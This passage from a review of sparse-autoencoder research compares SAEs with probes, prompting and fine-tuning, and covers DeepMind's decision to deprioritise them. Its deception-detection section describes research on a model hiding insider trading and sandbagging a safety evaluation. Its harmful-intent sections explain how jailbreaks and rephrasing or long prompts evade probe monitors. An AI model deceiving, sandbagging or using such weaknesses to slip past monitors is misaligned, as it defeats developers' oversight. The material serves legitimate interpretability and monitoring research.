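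One SAE latent failed under distribution shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. To test whether some SAE probes had failed because they included irrelevant latents, the researchers asked OpenAI's o1 to rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, so the main problem was that relevant latents didn't generalise.

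Anthropic's success on translated prompts came from a quite different experiment, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. Anthropic's classifier could combine many latents from across the whole prompt, and its SAE had been trained on an unusually large amount of relevant text. A developer relying on one latent from a general-purpose SAE is less protected against this kind of failure.

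Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the ReLU SAEs of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. This is some of the most direct evidence that better proxy metrics had not made SAEs much more useful for probing. Within Gemma Scope, the SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes.

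### Simpler ways to get the same results

The researchers did find some things that SAEs seemed especially good at. They then tried to reproduce each of them with a simpler method.

The researchers found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text in a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. It was also often active on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. But the researchers found the same problem when they looked at the sentences where ordinary logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

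The latent's one remaining advantage was that it agreed with the corrected labels on the mislabelled sentences considerably more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Another dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mostly on punctuation. The AI text was more likely to end in a full stop, and the human text in a space. The logistic regression baseline could have revealed this flaw too, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

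SAEs may still be more convenient for this kind of inspection, though they have not been shown to find flaws that other methods miss. Public sites already describe many latents, and an SAE probe can be broken down into several patterns, while a linear probe gives only one direction.

Kantamneni and colleagues thought that pooling might explain the slight advantage Anthropic found for SAEs. Anthropic had taken the maximum value over the prompt for both SAE latents and raw activations. A latent's maximum indicates whether its concept appeared somewhere in the prompt. A single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning, so taking its maximum mostly discards information. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that Anthropic had therefore compared the SAE with a weak baseline.

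They built a stronger one, which learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is a direction that detects the concept, and q is a direction that determines how much weight each token gets. Both directions are learned from the labelled data.

On a random subset of the datasets, last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baseline only 2.2% of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat it 19.6% of the time, which looks like real progress. When the baselines could also use the learned weighting, the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the SAEs' wins had come from reading the whole prompt while the baseline read one token. (Anthropic's single dataset might also have been one of the few that suit SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check, because they didn't have access to it.)

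A study by Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage for SAE probes on safety-related data, but only against single-token baselines. More tuning might still produce better SAE probes, but a fair comparison would require researchers to put the same effort into the baselines.

The study's main limitation is that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a perfect list of the model's own features might give probes only a small advantage, since a linear probe can already learn a good direction from examples. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against using SAEs to build probes than against the claim that SAEs find real features.

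### Detecting deception

Deception is closer to what people worried about AI safety want to detect. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a paper from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple, deliberately unrealistic data, then tested the probes in more complicated settings, including one where the model hides insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation.

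The main probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, the research team's online summary, was plain logistic regression. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Using SAE activations worked "less well".

The size of the difference depends on what the probe has to tell apart. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception, but the methods were much closer at separating deceptive from honest responses. The second ability is more important for a monitor, which has to recognise an honest answer to a question about insider trading.

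SAEs failed to beat the Apollo team's probe, even though the team acknowledged that it might partly detect text *about* deception and judged current probes insufficient as a robust defence. This comparison covered one model and a handful of scenarios, so the evidence is modest, but it is consistent with the results from the 113 datasets.

### AxBench

Steering might suit SAEs better, since Anthropic had already used latents to change Claude's behaviour in striking ways. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, built at Stanford, for comparing steering methods. It uses two layers from each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

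The researchers took the concepts from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, the positive examples were responses that a language model wrote to include it, and the negative examples were ordinary responses without it. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, while the SAE method used the latent whose description supplied the concept.

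AxBench has two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to recognise responses that contain the concept. The test includes some difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. In steering, the model answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept (c), whether it is relevant to the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

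score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This makes sense for steering, because it is easy to make a model mention a bridge if it doesn't also have to answer the question. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each method on half of the instructions for a concept, then scored the best strength on the other half.

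The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, original latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

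Prompting means asking a language model to rate the text, or telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction that is good for both tasks.

In AxBench, prompting was by far the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were well behind, but so were most methods that add a direction to activations, so the results count against steering through activations generally, as well as against SAEs. The original SAE latents beat linear probes, and difference in means beat the SAEs on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

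The detection results suggest that the SAEs scored poorly partly because of their labels. When the researchers used the training examples to choose a latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the latent whose description had defined the concept was often not the one that best detected it. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor SAE scores partly reflected the limits of automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. Counting words did almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so many of the test concepts were probably fairly shallow, or the synthetic text contained obvious clues to them.

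Better labels didn't help with steering, however. The latents chosen for detection steered slightly worse than the original ones.

### Choosing latents by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) offered an explanation. Steering depends on how a latent affects the model's output, and, as EleutherAI had found, the text that activates a latent may not reveal that effect. One latent in the study was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". Another had directions associated with "hair", and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

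To find latents of the useful sort, they multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into predictions. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then strengthened the latent while the model read a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked of those tokens. The latent's output score is roughly

output score = (1 − r / V) × p

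where r is that token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. A latent that makes its own tokens likely gets a high score. The test takes one run of the model and needs no labelled data.

High output scores occurred mostly in later layers, and the latents that had them were rarely activated by text that matched the tokens they promoted. Someone who picks latents by reading the text that activates them will therefore often pick ones that steer badly.

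Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, first with all the latents and then with only those whose output score was at least 0.1. The middle two rows of this table show their results, and the other rows show AxBench's original results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
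| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues' selected latents closed 40% of the gap between AxBench's original SAE scores and prompting at layer 20, and 35% at layer 31. Some of that improvement did not come from selection, since their rerun scored higher than AxBench's original even before they selected latents. Selection closed 32% of the gap between the rerun and prompting at layer 20, and only 12% at layer 31.

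Even these figures need careful interpretation, because Arad and colleagues used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and didn't rerun prompting or LoRA with them. They also averaged each of the three ratings over several answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench combines the ratings for each answer first. Suppose two answers are fluent, but one follows the instruction and lacks the concept, while the other includes the concept and ignores the instruction. Each scores 0 by itself, but averaging first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, which may help explain why the rerun scored higher before any selection.

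Selection also removes concepts from the test. An SAE that can steer towards only some of the 500 concepts doesn't help a user who needs one of the others, and its average over the concepts it covers isn't strictly comparable with a prompt's average over all 500.

Later papers give some support to selecting latents by their effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved average steering scores on three models, though the relative gain was smallest on the largest, Gemma 2 9B. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a newer method on Gemma 2 2B, in which a language model judges each latent using evidence about both the text that activates it and its effects. Averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, the method beat Arad and colleagues' filter by 30.5% and no filter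 by 23.2%. If both percentages use the same measure, the earlier filter did slightly worse than no filter. A 23.2% improvement on an unfiltered score of 0.140 would give about 0.17, far below the 0.731 that AxBench reported for prompting at that layer.

### Choosing better labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench more directly in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing in the subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They suspected that the latents' labels were at fault, so instead of asking a language model to describe each latent, they matched latents to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum.

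For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag was. They then discarded tags with few posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs. The SAEs were from Gemma Scope, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B.

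On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still less well than prompting. SAEs had mostly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept, and the remaining deficit seems to come more from damage to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

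The comparison with LoRA probably overstates how well SAEs perform. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE score comes from pairs selected because they matched well. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because tags are easier to understand, so LoRA might have improved too. The result still shows convincingly that AxBench's descriptions had lowered SAE scores.

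Why the pipeline works is less clear. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score, performance fell only modestly, which suggests that accurate labels matter more than Arad and colleagues' account implies. Very sparse SAEs weren't much better than less sparse ones, so L0 was again a poor predictor of usefulness.

The replies thus bring SAEs from near the bottom of AxBench to roughly the level of fine-tuning for concepts that an SAE represents well, but none brings them level with prompting. The best of these results also required labelled data, which loses much of the convenience of a method that was supposed to find concepts without it.

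### Removing knowledge

A determined user can often override a prompt's instructions with another prompt, so developers would prefer to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, which is called unlearning. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested whether SAEs could help, using two small Gemma models and multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of hazardous biology.

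They picked latents that were often active on text about the dangerous subject but rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents activated, they set its activation to a negative value. Setting it to zero had almost no effect.

The test included only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, to avoid counting lucky guesses. The measures of side effects were the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, and its added loss on ordinary web text. The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a standard method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text while preserving them elsewhere.

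On Gemma 2 2B, changing 10 to 20 SAE latents suppressed about as much knowledge as the unlearning method RMU. It did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects, but increased loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues described the side effects as "similar or larger" than RMU's, and thought that either SAEs or the methods of intervening on them would have to improve considerably for the approach to compete. The intervention also doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE can still access the knowledge.

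A control experiment replaced the latents' directions with random ones to test whether the directions mattered or any large disturbance would do. In Gemma 2 2B, this made unlearning much less effective. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have served mainly to detect the dangerous subject, with any large disturbance then being enough for unlearning. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), gives a more favourable account of the technique.

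### The advantage of labelled examples

All of these tests start with a named concept and examples of it, which favours supervised methods. A linear probe can learn exactly the distinction in the dataset, and RMU can train on exactly the text it is meant to affect. An SAE has to have learned a suitable latent without being trained for that concept, and someone then has to find the latent among thousands or millions. Wu and colleagues noted that their supervised methods required less compute than SAEs but needed the concepts in advance.

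The baselines' use of labels can't be the whole explanation for the SAEs' results. That advantage should shrink as labels become scarcer, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from SAEs even with only a few training examples. AxBench also took its concepts from descriptions of the SAEs' own features, which should have helped the SAEs.

For many practical purposes, it is fair to compare methods on concepts that are known in advance and for which examples are available. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons knows what it is looking for and can collect or generate examples, as Google DeepMind did for the harmful-intent experiment it reported in March 2025. For such tasks, the studies give little reason to choose an SAE over a probe, a prompt or fine-tuning.

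A probe can't be trained to find concepts that nobody has thought to label, because it needs labelled examples. None of the five studies set out to test whether sparse autoencoders can discover such concepts. The closest result was Anthropic's latent for academic formatting, which the team found while looking for something else.

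## Google DeepMind's test and its decision to deprioritise, March 2025

On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own comparison of SAEs with a simple baseline and announced that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Members of the team had designed the Gated and JumpReLU versions of SAEs and released Gemma Scope, which several of the other comparisons used. Smith and colleagues wrote up the work as informal notes because they didn't think it would make a good paper.

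### The reasoning behind the test

The team wasn't sure that a model has a single true set of concepts for an SAE to find, but thought that even imperfect understanding could be valuable if, for example, it showed whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. A rough approximation of the model's concepts might be enough for that. However, it was hard to tell whether work on SAEs was bringing anyone closer to such an approximation.

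Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually serve such ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a downstream task that other people cared about and that seemed likely to suit SAEs. They would count it as good evidence for SAEs if they beat a well-implemented baseline, or came close to it by a substantially different route. Even if SAEs failed, the task could be used to test future SAEs, as SAEBench had done with Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment.

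This reasoning works better for some goals than for others. If SAEs are meant to help people debug models, a somewhat better SAE should be somewhat more helpful, and there should be early signs of this. But if the goal is a complete list of features, a half-finished list might be useless.

### Why a few latents might generalise better

The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of kinds that were missing from the training data. A probe can learn three sorts of pattern from its training examples:

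- Noise is peculiar to those examples and doesn't help even with new prompts from the same source.
- A spurious correlation holds throughout the source but not elsewhere. For example, all the harmful prompts in a dataset might happen to be short.
- True signal holds everywhere.

With enough examples, most methods learn to ignore noise. How well a probe does out of distribution then depends on whether it has learned true signal or spurious correlations.

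The researchers expected sparsity to help with this because a dense probe (a linear probe on the raw activation) can pick up many faint cues at once. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that a good SAE would have a latent or a small group of latents for each. A k-sparse probe with a small k could then use the main concepts but would have too few latents to pick up the faint cues as well.

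### Disguised prompts and harmless lookalikes

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, the team combined AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, with an internal chat dataset and a set of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

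The researchers then made the task harder. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to get round a model's safety training, often by asking it to play a character. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful by placing a harmful request inside an innocent instruction, such as one to count the request's words. A probe that only reacted to alarming words would misclassify these prompts. The training data used four jailbreaks and two innocent instructions, and the OOD set used two new ones of each kind. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

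The dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the version tuned for conversation. The probes used activations from layer 20, where they were most reliable.

The team tried max-pooling over the prompt's tokens and using only the marker that closes the user's turn. Max-pooling was slightly better. Anthropic's study of prompts about biological weapons had found a larger benefit from max-pooling. Smith and colleagues suggested that the benefit was smaller in their task because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the closing marker.

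### What the probes could detect

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and at least 0.999 on the OOD data.

Probes that used a single latent generally did much worse, and couldn't fit even the training data. The best one came close to the dense probe in some cases, but only after the team adapted the SAE to conversations.

With more latents, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that fitting the training set took about 20 latents, but in the main text they say that five or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe, though usually not completely. The two figures may reflect different standards of success. The SAE probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe when the data changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

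The researchers also tested whether the SAE had lost relevant information. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and compared it with a probe on the activation itself. The table shows how much worse the reconstruction probe did.

| SAE | Training data | Test data from the same sources | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
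| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored only about 0.95 on the OOD data. This probe could use every active latent, so the limit on k can't explain why it did worse. The loss was tiny on in-distribution data, so anyone testing only on that data would have concluded that the reconstruction kept almost everything relevant to harmful intent.

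### Training on conversations

The researchers worried that their test had been unfair to SAEs, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts and not on the model's own replies. The SAEs might therefore have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation.

The team trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Each approach closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, to make room for new concepts, made no clear difference to the probes. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's training data also made no clear difference, which is surprising because it should have helped the SAE learn the relevant concepts. Smith and colleagues thought their setup might be too noisy to show modest improvements.

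### A cue in the punctuation

The SAEs did prove useful for checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They also found other differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final experiment.

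Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned the same cues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The final comparison therefore understates the SAEs' contribution, because the winning baseline was trained on data cleaned after an inspection that used SAEs.

The inspection may not have needed SAEs. Smith and colleagues weren't sure that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had also read the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without SAEs, and the DeepMind team thought that Kantamneni and colleagues' method would probably have worked here too. Since the aim is to learn about the data, the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model that the probe will monitor. Researchers could inspect the data with a small model that already has SAEs, then train a probe on a larger model.

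### How far the dense probe's success extends

Smith and colleagues were as surprised by the dense probe's success as by the SAEs' failure, and they expected linear probes to have many uses as monitors that need little compute. Later work suggests that the probe's score of 0.999 was unusually high.

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. One such probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, was 99.5% accurate on data like its training data but caught only 29% of the requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with innocent content but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. Most of these false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o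 rephrased the prompts, so the probes had mainly learned how harmful requests were phrased. The DeepMind probe had an advantage here because its training data included harmless requests containing harmful text, and the team had removed the formatting cues it knew about.

Google DeepMind also had difficulty preparing probes for real use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, 70% of those disguised with known jailbreaks, and 99% of those placed in very long prompts. A redesigned probe based on the most suspicious short stretch of text missed 2% of the jailbreaks and 3% of the attacks in long prompts. The work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, so the team was right that probes could be useful monitors,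 although the simplest kind wasn't good enough.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared dense and SAE probes on harder data. He trained each probe on all but one of a large group of datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. Here the SAE probes could use all of the latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's average AUROC was 0.912 and the SAE probe's was 0.838, but results varied a lot by dataset. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets but did far worse on a few large ones. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 68.3%. This shows that dense probes aren't always more accurate, but the SAE probe may not have been better at ranking prompts, because accuracy also depends on where the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" falls.

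Dense probes are still improving. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the probe's AUROC on HarmBench, which it had not been trained on, from about 0.81 to 0.91. Labelling the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as calling them malicious and benign.

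These studies weaken the claim that dense probes are nearly perfect much more than the claim that they usually beat SAE probes. They also show a limitation of the March 2025 test. The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE could have tied with it but could hardly have beaten it. Testing whether sparse probes generalise better requires data on which dense probes fail, and results on such data so far depend on the model and the dataset.

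### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the SAE probes' poor generalisation, and guessed that several of them applied at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case a short list of latents can't capture it, even if every latent matches a concept the model uses. That might be a fundamental problem for sparse autoencoders, since people want to detect things like harmful intent. Harmful intent might instead be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, though it would then be surprising that a dense probe generalised so well.

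The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly, for example because of absorption.

Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE altogether, so that a probe has to approximate them with other latents.

Finally, the SAE may represent spurious cues as clearly as meaningful concepts. Suppose every latent has a strength of 1 when active. If a "danger" latent is active on 80% of harmful training prompts and 10% of harmless ones, its average strength differs by 0.7 between the two groups. If a "question mark" latent is active on 75% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones, its average strength differs by 0.75, so a probe that picks the single latent with the largest difference will pick the "question mark" latent. Sparsity removes many faint cues, but it doesn't remove a strong one like this. Something similar had already happened in the early version of the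 experiment.

The evidence only partly separates these explanations. The dense probe succeeded, so the activations must contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. The reconstruction probe's lower score suggests that the SAE lost or distorted some of that information. This result and the benefit of training on conversations both support the explanations based on missing or badly learned concepts. However, nobody knows which concepts a perfect SAE would contain, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain with a perfect SAE.

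Fomin's results are some evidence that spurious cues were not the main problem, at least in his data. He identified 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted latents in the Llama probe as shortcuts, meaning their weight depended on a particular dataset being in the training data. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents made up for them. In a similar experiment on Gemma, removing the shortcuts improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

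One reader of the DeepMind post suggested testing SAEs instead on how well they predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The model may have a concept close to harmful intent that doesn't quite match the benchmark's labels. A dense probe can learn to fit the labels anyway, while an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model uses. Failure to predict the model's behaviour would therefore be clearer evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

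### What the team decided

The team said that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" but that SAEs would remain one of its tools. It thought that they were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It was not committing to give up on SAEs, and did not think that they were useless or that no one should work on them.

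Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the negative results on probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, on steering in AxBench, and on unlearning by Farrell and colleagues. They argued that no single failure meant much, because no one yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But they thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. Most of the successes they knew of involved niche settings or simple concepts, such as whether text was a regular expression (a code for matching patterns in text). They also had doubts because of known faults in SAEs, such as absorption.

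The studies make a stronger argument together than any one of them does alone, but they aren't fully independent. They relied heavily on Gemma models, and mostly on the team's own Gemma Scope SAEs, so a weakness in those SAEs could have affected several of the results. Members of the team had also helped to write two of the three outside papers.

The team advised people still working on SAEs to spend much less effort improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It wanted them to study the faults that limited SAEs on practical tasks, and praised Matryoshka SAEs as a small change that addressed a known fault. The team itself planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how models differ.

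The team continued to produce SAEs, and in December 2025 it released a set for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind said that fundamental research on such tools was still a lower priority, but that it hoped the community would find them useful. The new SAEs used Matryoshka training and a penalty on latents that activate very often, and the team made the chat versions by fine-tuning, as it had recommended in March. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "less excited" about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour. One open problem they listed was finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

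### What did the test measure?

The decision started an argument on the social network X, and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied it into the comments on the post. The phrase "fundamental SAE research" puzzled Tom McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire. He said he cared about interpreting models and wasn't attached to a particular method. He was excited that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, could teach people something new.

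Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people had originally hoped for more than that. They wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He wrote that the first hope was still promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and that the team had tested the other two.

Marks disagreed. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people could understand. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good SAEs become. He therefore thought the result was more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability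 to help.

Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. He also cited other failed applications, the growing list of faults in SAEs, and how contrived most of the successes seemed. His team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. He argued that if people were to justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs had to work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a score slightly below the dense probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent wasn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

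Marks seems to be right about the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better, and their first explanation describes how it could do worse. But Marks's argument doesn't cover the reconstruction result. An SAE with nothing missing would rebuild the activation exactly, so a probe on the reconstruction would do as well as one on the original. The drop of 0.048 is therefore due to a defect in these particular SAEs. Nanda's practical point also still holds, because someone who wants to catch harmful prompts can reasonably choose the dense probe without knowing why the SAE did worse.

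The two also differed over what it means when a simple baseline beats an SAE. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and unclear latents should count against SAEs in particular. But he didn't consider a linear probe an interpretability method when people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. He argued that when such a probe beats an SAE, people should conclude that the task needed interpretability less than they had thought. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, but still thought that SAEs had achieved too little for the effort spent on them.

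Marks thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. In his earlier work on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, people removed gender-related latents without needing labelled examples of gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since been shown to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought.

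Further down the comments, Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features probably needed to revise their views, though he had never relied on that hope himself. Like the DeepMind team, he expected that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and partial version should be useful already. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to cases where the problem is known but no dataset can isolate it. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that tells people what it believes from one that repeats their own beliefs back to them. Another commenter doubted that this would be a problem in practice if developers put a lot of effort into creating the data.

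## Tasks on which sparse autoencoders proved useful, 2025–2026

Probing, steering and unlearning start with a concept that someone has already named. From 2025 on, SAEs did better on tasks that aimed to find out which concepts mattered, such as explaining why people click on some headlines more than others. The concepts found can be familiar ones. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argued that most of the conflicting results could be explained by the difference between discovery tasks like this one and detection tasks, such as deciding whether a text mentions dogs.

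In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advised people with a clear target to build a dataset for it instead. In a conference talk a day later, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses he hadn't expected. He said they had done worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when he more or less knew which concept he wanted.

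### Why discovery suits an unsupervised method

For known concepts, a probe has the advantage of labelled examples. An SAE calculates its latents from the same activation that a probe reads, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, and in practice they lose some. Prompting, which did best in AxBench, has the advantage that developers train language models to follow instructions, as Peng and colleagues point out, and "mention this concept" is an easy instruction.

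SAEs are better than probes for discovery, because a researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe, and there are far too many concepts to try them all. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, many of them interpretable, and researchers can use ordinary statistics to find the ones associated with whatever they want to explain.

Errors in latents also matter less when looking for hypotheses than when building a detector. Suppose a latent for surprise is inactive on 40% of the headlines that express surprise. A detector built on this latent would miss those headlines, but someone looking for hypotheses only needs the latent to be active often enough to show an association with clicks. They can then ask a language model to check every headline for surprise, and drop the hypothesis if the association disappears. A fault like absorption, which could make a monitor unusable, may therefore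 be tolerable when looking for hypotheses. A concept with no latent is a bigger problem, because it never appears on the list of candidates.

Peng and colleagues accept that their argument won't persuade people who think the most important problems involve known concepts. In the discussion that Marks started under Google DeepMind's March post, one participant thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses, but wasn't sure they were better than methods that work without access to a model's internals or without expensive training beforehand.

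### Hypotheses about text

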